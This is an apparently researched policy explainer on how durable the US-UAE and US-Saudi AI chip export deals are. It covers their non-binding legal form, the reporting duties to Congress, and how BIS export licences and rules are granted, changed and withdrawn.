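# How durable are AI chip deals negotiated by a US administration?

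## The chip deals and what it means for them to last

Since May 2025, the United States has reached agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia that would allow both countries to buy advanced American AI chips. In return, both have promised to invest very large sums in the United States and to protect the technology from outsiders, especially China. President Donald Trump's administration negotiated the agreements, and Congress has not voted on either. A *chip deal* is an agreement that exchanges access to AI chips for investment and security promises, and the *partner state* is the government that makes those promises. How durable such deals are depends on what a later administration or Congress does with them.

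### AI chips and export control

An AI chip is a processor that data centres use to train and run AI models. Most of the chips in the Gulf deals are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, particularly its Blackwell generation, though its rival AMD also sells into Saudi Arabia. Because the chips use so much power, companies usually give the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) of electricity. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company Humain plans to deploy about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84MW of capacity, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). At that ratio, a 1GW site would hold something like 320,000 chips, though power capacity converts only roughly to chip numbers.

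The US government treats these chips as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The House Republican Policy Committee names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal framework for restricting their export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Where the rules require permission, BIS grants or refuses an *export licence*, which lets a named exporter ship to a named recipient, usually with conditions.

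American officials worry mainly that the best chips could end up in Chinese hands through third countries. The UAE looked risky because China is its largest trading partner and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both operate there, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story KSL carried the week of the deal. A source had also told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China ran through the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. Under President Joe Biden, BIS drew up a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and gave the Gulf states, in the middle tier, limited access. The Trump administration scrapped that rule, but sellers still needed a licence to ship to the Gulf, so Gulf governments still needed Washington's agreement.

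Trump's officials had their own reasons for the chip deals. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said he wants the whole world to run on American AI technology (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Washington also wanted to keep Saudi Arabia from depending on Chinese systems, and American AI companies were looking for wealthy investors, as Fortune (2025) noted when Trump visited Riyadh.

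### The UAE deal

The US and UAE governments announced their deal in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is four paragraphs long, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same text under the same title (2025). It establishes a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The United States agrees to facilitate closer technology cooperation, including a 1GW data centre as part of a planned 5GW cluster in Abu Dhabi that must meet American security standards. Both governments agree to make it easier for UAE funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days. The framework does not specify a number of chips, a sum of money, an end date, or what happens if one side stops meeting its commitments.

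Most of what people call "the deal" therefore comes from press releases. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 will build the ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, and American companies will operate the data centres. Only US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers may use the computing power. The UAE also promises strict measures against diversion, where chips or access to them reach someone without permission, and the two governments are to tighten checks on who the customers are.

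According to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) from the same day, the UAE commits to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The White House presented these commitments as support for a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment plan that the UAE had promised in March, two months before the chip deal. The two governments' four-paragraph framework does not include the promise to match data centres. Either a longer text exists, or the White House was describing an understanding that the governments left out of the framework.

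The best-known term of the deal comes from a press report. Evertiq's *US to allow UAE to import millions of Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) summarises a Reuters story about a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027, and possibly to 2030. Under the draft, 100,000 of these a year could go to G42, and American companies with large AI operations would probably share the rest. Reuters noted at the time that the White House and Commerce Department statements did not mention greater access to advanced chips. In spring 2026, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The quoted passage makes access conditional on security compliance and gives no quantity.

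The Emirati side has published more about security than the American side. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, described a "Regulated Technology Environment" that every approved Emirati buyer must adopt, with physical and cyber protections, regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. G42 is also piloting a system that would show its American partners in real time who is using the chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called that system voluntary, so G42 could presumably drop it without breaking the deal. The published framework does not mention China, but Reuters reported that the UAE made the much weightier promise to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips, and to invest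 in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Part of this has a precedent under Biden. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 under an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which the two companies developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. According to the UAE Embassy, the agreement sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. G42 had already begun to remove Chinese hardware and sell its Chinese investments under American pressure. In the 2025 deal, the governments themselves exchanged security promises for technology.

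The framework called for a working group within 30 days, but the group first met on 26 March 2026, about ten months later, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). At the meeting, the Emirati side said it stood by its $1.4 trillion pledge. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, attended and said that Congress highly valued the partnership, though Congress has not backed this with a vote.

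### The Saudi deal

The Saudi deal came in two stages. On 13 May 2025, in Riyadh, Trump announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the commitment as a set of deals in energy, defence, technology and minerals. The AI part consisted mostly of company plans. DataVolt, a Saudi firm, was "moving forward with plans" to spend $20 billion on AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States, and a group that included DataVolt, Google, Oracle and AMD was to invest $80 billion across the two countries, as Fortune (2025) reported from the White House statement. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, had recently founded Humain, which it owns.

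A government-to-government memorandum of understanding on AI followed in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes its terms in one sentence: the kingdom gets access to leading American systems, and American technology gets protection from foreign influence. The crown prince raised the investment pledge to almost $1 trillion in the same round of announcements. A day later the two foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership and called it a historic step in a joint statement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*. The State Department said the partnership covers "the supply of advanced semiconductors", AI infrastructure and "high-value investments", according to MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025).

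The Saudi deal mentions chips openly, unlike the UAE framework, but seems looser on investment. The November fact sheet has no equivalent of the Emirati promise to match each data centre at home with one in the United States. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, remarked that the lofty official summaries might lead readers to suspect the two governments of making agreements to make agreements. It found the concrete part in the chip exports that the Commerce Department authorised during the same visit.

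No other partner state has a deal of quite this kind, though a few arrangements come near it:

- Bahrain signed a joint statement on an "Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership" with the United States in June 2026, according to nasser.bh's *Signing of the Joint Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Partnership* (2026). The name suggests general cooperation on AI more than an exchange of chips for investment.
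- Qatar accounts for $1.2 trillion of the deals that the White House counted on Trump's May 2025 tour, but the White House did not link that figure to chips.
- Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors, took in the UAE in January 2026 alongside Japan, South Korea, Britain and others. It has since gained a consortium of investors that includes Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund.

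### Licences and deliveries up to December 2026

Announcing a deal does not authorise exports, and the licences came slowly. BIS issued the first ones under the UAE deal in October 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. It did so after the UAE had committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, according to TechInformed, citing Bloomberg and Reuters. None of those chips were for G42, according to The National (2025). In early November Microsoft had clearance to ship Nvidia chips to the UAE, which Semafor's *Microsoft ships Nvidia chips to UAE after US approval* (2025) called the first such approval since the May deal. Microsoft already had more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the country under Biden-era licences, Fortune (2025) reported the same day.

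The Gulf companies received their own authorisation on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). They must meet security and reporting requirements, with BIS monitoring them. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) calls the sale a core component of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The authorised amounts were small compared with the plans. G42's was about a third of its share for one year under the reported draft, and Humain's was less than 6 percent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it had said earlier that day it planned to buy.

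On 8 May 2026, almost a year after the signing, Ambassador Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that a first shipment of advanced chips had reached the UAE and that more would follow, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The South China Morning Post identified the chips as Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Microsoft already had advanced chips in the country, so the ambassador presumably meant the first for the Emirati side. The embassy's account gives no quantity. In July 2026 the United States also eased its licensing rules for the UAE, which The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described as a reward for Emirati support during the war.

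The war has also changed plans for the data centres that will house the chips. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, the campus's first 1GW cluster, as a possible target. By September, Reuters's sources expected the 5GW project to become a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground. They expected the first phase to go ahead largely as planned, with its first 200MW due before the end of 2026, and G42 said work was on schedule.

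Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that AMD, Cisco and Humain had announced that a system of AMD's MI355X processors was already serving customers there, and they plan to add up to 250MW from 2027. Most of the Nvidia chips are still to come. Humain's 27,000-GPU programme starts in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027, and 50MW of the new capacity is for an American customer whom Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The programme would fit under the November 2025 ceiling of 35,000 chips if that ceiling still applies, but the ceiling counts Blackwell equivalents, so newer, faster chips would use it up sooner.

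### Three senses of durability

Durability here means how far a deal survives a change of president or Congress. A deal survives in law if its permissions and promises still stand, and in practice if chips keep arriving and the data centres keep running. It survives in the partner's expectations if the partner government still believes in the deal enough to plan around it, for instance by spending billions on data centres that will use only American chips.

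A chip deal can remain in force on paper after it has ended in practice. Suppose a new president leaves the UAE framework unchanged, but BIS tightens its rules again and lets licence applications pile up. G42 would get no chips, yet the United States would not have broken the framework, because it sets no chip number or deadline. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when the deal was in place from May but G42 had no authorisation until November.

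Chips can also stay in use after the rules change. The Biden administration licensed Microsoft's GPUs in the UAE, and the Trump administration then threw out Biden's main rule on AI chips. Microsoft was still using the GPUs there in November 2025 to serve AI models to customers. This is a weak test, since the new administration wanted to send more chips, but it does show that installed chips don't depend on the next rule the way future shipments do.

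Expectations can weaken even when licences and shipments stay the same. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, who had personally championed Nvidia's business in the Gulf, lost his position at the top of the company in a scandal. No licence changed, but Hancock found Gulf governments worried that the upheaval would make Washington more reluctant to approve further exports. The analysts she spoke to were less worried. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the G42 and Humain deals were safe because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but announce fewer new ones.

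Outsiders cannot easily tell what a partner state expects. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the UAE was "not hedging" between American technology and anyone else's, but he is an ambassador and was speaking in Washington. A better sign would be whether Emirati firms keep Chinese suppliers in reserve. When the deal was new, Soliman thought it let the UAE move closer to the United States on chips and cloud computing while preserving its trade with China.

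A partner state would most like an *assurance*, a promise that it will keep receiving chips if it meets its side of the bargain. The State Department's line about continued access in return for security compliance is close to one, but the framework itself contains no such promise. This gap matters more because the UAE's investment pledge runs for ten years from 2025, while Trump's term ends in January 2029. About six of those years will fall under later presidents who made the UAE no such promise.

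## Treaty, executive agreement or non-binding promise: what the deals are in law

Whether a promise to the UAE or Saudi Arabia would bind a later president depends first on its legal form. A US president can make a commitment to another government through a treaty, an agreement that Congress has authorised, an agreement on the president's authority alone, or a non-binding arrangement.

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding written agreement between states, so an agreement that the president makes alone binds the United States as fully as one the Senate has approved, as Nyarko explains in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. Americans use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate, and call the other binding ones *executive agreements*. The two forms differ within the United States, in who must approve them and who can withdraw from them.

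### Who consents and who can leave

Two thirds of the Senate must consent before the president can ratify a treaty (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Leaving a treaty is easier. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without going back to the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out Senator Barry Goldwater's lawsuit over it. Congress can try to prevent such exits, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the Senate's or Congress's approval. A new president inherits existing treaties and must keep each one until it ends on its own terms, usually some months after giving notice. Few agreements are now made as treaties. The Senate approved only 19 under Barack Obama, the lowest figure since Gerald Ford's presidency, according to Nyarko.

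Congress can instead authorise an agreement by a simple majority in both chambers, making it a congressional-executive agreement. Congress voted on the finished text of the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, but much more often it passes a broad statute in advance and the president negotiates under it. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave such an agreement without Congress's approval. Any law Congress has passed to carry out the agreement stays in force until Congress repeals it, even if the president withdraws.

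A president can also make a binding agreement under Article II of the Constitution alone, without the consent of anyone outside the executive branch. A successor can end the agreement on the same authority, but the United States has to honour it until then. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements for settling claims against foreign governments, but the courts have said little about how much further the power goes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has relied on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the US-Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund. The fund is an investment deal between governments, so a president might well think the same authority covers a binding chip deal.

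A non-binding arrangement creates political expectations but no obligation under international law. The executive branch can make one without outside approval, and either government can drop it at any time, including after a change of president. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form. At least one federal appeals court has held that Article II also lets the president make non-binding commitments to foreign companies, if they are consistent with the president's domestic powers. An assurance to G42 or Humain might qualify.

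### Where the chip deals fit

The published wording of the UAE framework could be read as binding or non-binding. The governments "have agreed" to set up a partnership based on "joint commitments", and the United States "will facilitate" cooperation. Lawyers who want to keep a text non-binding usually avoid "agree" and write "intend" or "should". American officials have also talked as if the deal were binding. After the working group met in March 2026, the State Department referred to an "agreement signed in May 2025" and called the American commitments "ironclad", according to a press release reprinted by UAE Preferred, a site promoting Emirati investment in the United States.

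Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), American officials decide whether a deal is legally binding by asking whether the governments intended it to be, and how significant and specific the promises are. Vague promises with no objective way to judge whether anyone has kept them do not normally count as binding agreements.

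By that test, the UAE framework looks non-binding. It sets no chip numbers and has no clause on when it takes effect or how to leave it. The working group first met months after its deadline, and neither government seems to have called the delay a breach. The word "ironclad" reflects how strongly current officials feel about the promise, and their successors may feel differently.

If the two governments signed a longer text and kept it private, that text could be binding. Under US law it would have to be an executive agreement rather than a treaty, because the Senate hasn't voted on one, and the administration would have to name its legal authority for it. That might be Article II of the Constitution, or perhaps the Export Control Reform Act, since the State Department sometimes cites statutes that don't mention international agreements.

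The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) counts the Saudi memorandum of November 2025 among the "landmark agreements" that the two leaders "finalized". Calling a document a memorandum does not settle its legal status, but the State Department has treated several others as non-binding, including one with Iran in June 2026 and ones with Poland and Romania on foreign disinformation. In their joint statement on the partnership that followed, the Saudi and American foreign ministers wrote of a "firm commitment" to innovation and a long-term partnership on economic security (Riyadh Daily, *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*), terms too general for anyone to measure whether either side had kept them.

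Both deals are therefore most likely non-binding, though the evidence is thinner for the Saudi one because its public descriptions are so short. Washington and Riyadh do make binding agreements on smaller matters. The State Department has listed one on motor vehicle safety standards, made under the general authority that Congress gave the US Trade Representative.

### One chip promise in four forms

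Suppose the United States promised the UAE in 2025 to license 100,000 advanced chips a year to G42 until 2035, as long as G42 passed its security audits. Suppose too that the binding versions of this deal let either side leave with a year's notice, and that a president who opposes the deal takes office on 20 January 2029.

| Form of the promise | What the new president could do that day | What the United States would still owe |
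|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Give notice, without asking the Senate | Chips for one more year |
| Agreement approved by Congress, with the chip quota also in a statute | Give notice, though opponents might challenge this in court, and ask Congress to repeal the quota | Chips for one more year under the agreement, and the quota until Congress repeals it |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | Give notice, without asking anyone | Chips for one more year |
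| Non-binding arrangement | Drop the promise | Nothing in law |

The table makes the binding forms look stronger than they would be in practice, because BIS has to approve the exports whatever form the deal takes. The president could tell BIS at any time to stop approving licences for G42, and shipments would stop whether or not the deal was binding. This would break international law under a treaty or executive agreement, but would be a change of policy under a non-binding arrangement.

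A binding promise would give the UAE more leverage. Governments choose binding agreements partly because breaking one can damage a government's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties even when no court will enforce it, according to Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements*. The UAE could stop its investments and correctly say that the United States had broken the agreement first. If the agreement provided for arbitration, the UAE could also claim compensation. But an American judge would be unlikely to order BIS to issue a licence based on an international agreement alone. A statute that clearly set the quota would give G42's American suppliers a better argument in court, and the president could not repeal it without Congress.

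The new president might not need to withdraw. The promise depends on G42 passing its audits, and American officials would have a large say in whether it passed. Any real agreement on chips would probably also have an exception for national security, which a president could invoke on the first day while claiming to keep the agreement. So the wording of the conditions might matter as much as the legal form, and a loosely worded treaty could protect the UAE less than a tightly worded executive agreement.

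### The duty to tell Congress

Congress does not vote on executive agreements that the president makes alone, but it has a right to know about them. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making binding agreements without its involvement and sometimes without its knowledge. The Act did not cover non-binding arrangements until 2022, when Congress extended it to "qualifying non-binding instruments", meaning mainly those that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy.

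Every month, the Secretary of State must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of each agreement and qualifying instrument that the government concluded the month before, with a detailed description of the legal authority for it. The State Department must then publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect. The duty applies to every agency that negotiates such agreements, so the Commerce Department's part in the UAE deal does not exempt it.

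The UAE framework and the Saudi memorandum seem clearly to qualify for reporting to Congress. Officials deciding whether an instrument qualifies consider, among other things, its importance to relations with the other country and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. If the State Department disagreed, the chair or senior minority member of either committee could make the instrument qualify automatically by writing to the Secretary about it. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power in April 2025 to ask for the arrangements with El Salvador on detaining deportees, and the department sent Congress the diplomatic notes in its May report. Four members of Congress, two of them from the minority party, can therefore demand the text of either chip deal.

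Some promises could still go unrecorded or unpublished. Officials must write down the substance of a binding oral agreement, but the Act has no clear equivalent for non-binding ones. If Emirati officials made their reported promise about China orally, and only as a political commitment, perhaps nobody has to write it down. Under the U.S. Code, the department also need not publish technical project annexes to an agreement it has already published. A schedule of chip deliveries for the Abu Dhabi campus might count as such an annex.

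It is unclear whether the State Department reported either chip deal to Congress. The press releases containing the UAE framework lack the statement of legal authority that the Act requires. The Congressional Research Service's September 2026 review mentions neither deal, but it covers only a selection of what the department has reported. Any reported deal should appear in the department's own lists of legal authorities, which ran to July 2026 at the time of that review. If either deal is listed as a non-binding instrument, the stated authority is almost certainly Article II, the only authority the department has given for any such instrument.

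It is hard to infer much from a missing entry, because the State Department often publishes agreements late or not at all. It reported 311 agreements and non-binding instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *International Commitments* (2026). It published about 86 percent of what it should have in the same period, but only about 53 percent on time. Most of that period fell under Biden, and publication then got much worse, according to *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026). By March 2026 the department had not posted the text of any binding agreement that had taken effect since June 2025, and it had posted non-binding ones only sporadically.

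Scott Anderson has an interest in the dispute, as general counsel of the institute behind Lawfare, the online publication that sued the department over these lapses in March 2026. But on 31 August a federal judge rejected most of the government's motion to dismiss, so the case will go ahead. CREW, the watchdog group representing Lawfare, says the missing documents include May 2025 agreements with Saudi Arabia and Qatar on defence sales and investment. Its summary of the case does not mention AI chips, but the Saudi documents date from the month of Trump's visit to Riyadh and the first Saudi investment pledge.

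Full disclosure would still leave Congress without a vote, and the Cato Institute (2026) distinguishes transparency from consent. A senator who read the whole UAE deal and opposed it would have to persuade colleagues to pass a law against it.

### Whether the form makes an agreement last

Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar, tested whether treaties outlive executive agreements. A draft of his study covers all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that appeared between 1982 and 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of binding agreements. He used survival analysis to estimate the chance that an agreement still on the list would drop off in a given year. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after he controlled for other things that might affect an agreement's lifespan, including which president was in office.

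The published version compares treaties with congressional-executive agreements, their closest substitute, and reaches the same result. Nyarko argues that a treaty takes a president more effort, because finding 67 votes in the Senate requires time and political favours, and that making this effort shows the partner that the commitment is serious. *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine's reply to Nyarko, compares this to posting a holiday card instead of sending an email.

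This explanation also leads to the main objection to using the study as advice. If presidents save treaties for promises they already mean to keep, those promises may last because they were firm from the start, and the Senate's vote may add little. Nyarko could control for recorded facts, such as the president in office, but nobody records how firmly a government meant a promise. The study therefore can't show that the UAE deal would last as long as the average treaty if Trump sent it to the Senate. This matters less for Nyarko's own argument, because a partner can still learn something from the choice of form even if the form itself has no effect.

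A second problem is that Nyarko, as Koremenos (2019) noted in another reply, uses an agreement's lifespan as a stand-in for its durability. An agreement can leave the list because it served its purpose and expired on schedule, or stay on it for decades after both governments have begun to ignore it. An importer waiting for chips cares more about whether an agreement still works in practice than whether it survives in law, which is what the study measures.

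The study also leaves out non-binding arrangements because *Treaties in Force* doesn't list them, so it has no estimate for deals like the UAE's. By Nyarko's logic, a partner should trust these deals least, since they take the least political effort from a president. That inference is weaker now that presidents rarely use treaties. When the Senate approves only 19 in eight years, the lack of one is weak evidence of how serious a president is.

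### Why governments choose non-binding deals

Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, and that many of the most consequential recent American agreements have been wholly or largely non-binding. They built two databases with more than 3,000 non-binding agreements and identified two main kinds, joint statements and formal non-binding agreements. The UAE framework reads like a joint statement, while the Saudi memorandum is probably closer to a formal non-binding agreement.

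They attribute presidents' preference for non-binding deals in large part to American law. The president avoids the Senate, and until 2022 the executive branch did not have to report these arrangements to Congress. Governments also value the speed. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the United States said that non-binding instruments allow cooperation "with minimal procedural or other requirements". Trump's officials concluded the UAE framework during a presidential visit, whereas a Senate debate might have taken a year or more and ended in defeat.

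A non-binding deal also has advantages for the partner state. A binding one might have made the UAE's investment pledge a legal obligation. According to the State Department's account of the March 2026 meeting, Emirati officials wanted closer alignment with American technology while preserving the country's "sovereign decision-making". A government that wants to keep its options open may not press the other side for a binding promise. Duncan Hollis, writing for Lawfare, still counts non-binding arrangements among the tools that can achieve significant foreign policy goals.

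Some non-binding promises have lasted a long time. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, Richard Nixon's government and China set out their positions on Taiwan and agreed to work towards normal relations. The Senate never voted on it, yet presidents of both parties cited it for decades. It lasted because both governments kept finding it useful, and because keeping to it mostly meant maintaining a position.

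A second communiqué with China, from 1982, is a closer match for the chip deals because it was about future sales. Ronald Reagan's government said it intended to reduce American arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but gave no amounts or end date. Ten years later George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and his successors kept selling arms while still citing the communiqué as part of American policy. China has complained about the sales ever since, but without a figure or deadline in the text it has never been able to show exactly when the United States broke its word. The UAE would have the same difficulty if a future president let chip exports dwindle.

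## How permission to export chips is given and withdrawn

A future president who wanted fewer chips to reach the Gulf would work through BIS and would probably not need to change the 2025 deals. The Export Control Reform Act leaves the licensing procedure to the Commerce Secretary, and BIS sets the details in the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which goods need a licence, and for which countries and companies.

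Since 2025 BIS has allowed AI chip exports by declining to enforce a rule, licensing particular sales, approving named companies to buy without a licence, and rewriting the regulations. A decision not to enforce is the easiest to undo and a regulation is the hardest, though BIS has suspended even a regulation within six weeks.

### The diffusion rule and the decision not to enforce it

Five days before Trump took office in January 2025, the Biden administration published its last big chip rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or the diffusion rule. Exporters already needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to some countries. The diffusion rule extended that requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 close allies would have faced almost no restriction, while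 most other countries would have had a cap on chips. The cap could rise if sellers and buyers met strict security and reporting standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

Two days before that deadline, on the day Trump announced the Saudi investment pledge in Riyadh, BIS issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS complained that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and promised one regulation to rescind it formally and another to replace it.

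A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS sent a rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew that rule about two weeks later, according to the blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer meant to replace the diffusion rule. BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026 as part of a wider rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

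In between, BIS enforced the worldwide requirement only for some destinations. The regulations sort countries into lettered groups, and group D covers countries of concern to American officials over national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4), and those under an American arms embargo (D:5). BIS kept requiring licences for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from a few that also belong to groups for friendlier countries, and stopped requiring them for nearly all others. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, so sellers still needed licences to ship there.

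The announcement also left exporters unsure whether an older rule still applied. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence to sell AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, wherever the company itself was. The diffusion rule had folded this requirement into the new worldwide one, which BIS had now stopped enforcing. On 31 May 2026, more than a year later, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement still applied. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice from BIS".

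By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had looked at the announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce had replied that the press release only marked the start of a process. GAO disagreed, because the order not to enforce was definite and Commerce could not name any procedure it belonged to. The finding had little practical force. GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, as two Holland & Knight lawyers, Rosenbaum and Levitt, pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

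As the law firm Pillsbury warned, no legally valid action had exempted exporters from the diffusion rule. A company that sent a large order to Switzerland without a licence in the summer of 2025 was relying on an instruction from Kessler that he or a successor could have reversed overnight. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so in theory a new administration could still seek them for that shipment in early 2030. The company would have a strong defence, since BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the company could not have held BIS to that announcement for its next order.

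### Licences for particular sales

The first chips under the Gulf deals were exported with individual licences. Each licence covers a set quantity of goods and normally lasts four years. BIS decides on applications together with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and if the departments disagree, they can take the dispute to a cabinet-level board and eventually to the president.

Section 750.8 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. BIS can stop a shipment at any stage, and if the goods have already left, it can order the carrier to return or unload them. In May 2024 BIS revoked some of the licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei. Intel had received its licence during Trump's first term.

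The Act entitles an exporter to a formal hearing before BIS revokes its licence as a penalty for breaking the rules. The exporter gets no hearing if BIS revokes the licence because the government has changed its mind about the buyer, but it has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS.

BIS would rarely need to revoke anything, though, because licences run out. A buyer that reaches its ceiling, such as Humain's 35,000 chips, has to apply again. BIS can also change the standard it applies to new applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this in January 2026 for certain chips bound for China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. A later administration could tighten the standard for Saudi applications.

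Humain's permission to buy chips seems to be of this kind. BIS has published no rule for Saudi Arabia like the one it made for the UAE in July 2026.

### The UAE's list of approved buyers

The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* took effect on 10 July 2026. It moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group made up mostly of close American allies. In its press release *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS attributed the change to the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its commitment to preventing diversion, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

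Exports to countries in group A:5 can normally use a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which removes the need for individual licences for many sensitive goods, including some military ones. For the UAE, BIS limited STA to recipients on a new list, supplement no. 8.

Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would by itself have freed every company there from the licence requirement for AI chips, including resellers and companies that BIS had never checked. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the less powerful controlled chips by adding the UAE to it by name. For the most powerful, it announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement in the UAE. As the law firm Covington explained, that requirement existed only because the diffusion rule had not been formally repealed. Kessler had called the Biden policies behind the rule "ill-conceived" fourteen months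 before his bureau used it to control chips in the UAE.

BIS then exempted the recipients on its list:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 (G42's cloud business) | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
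| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in AI | Licence needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed | No | Not applicable |

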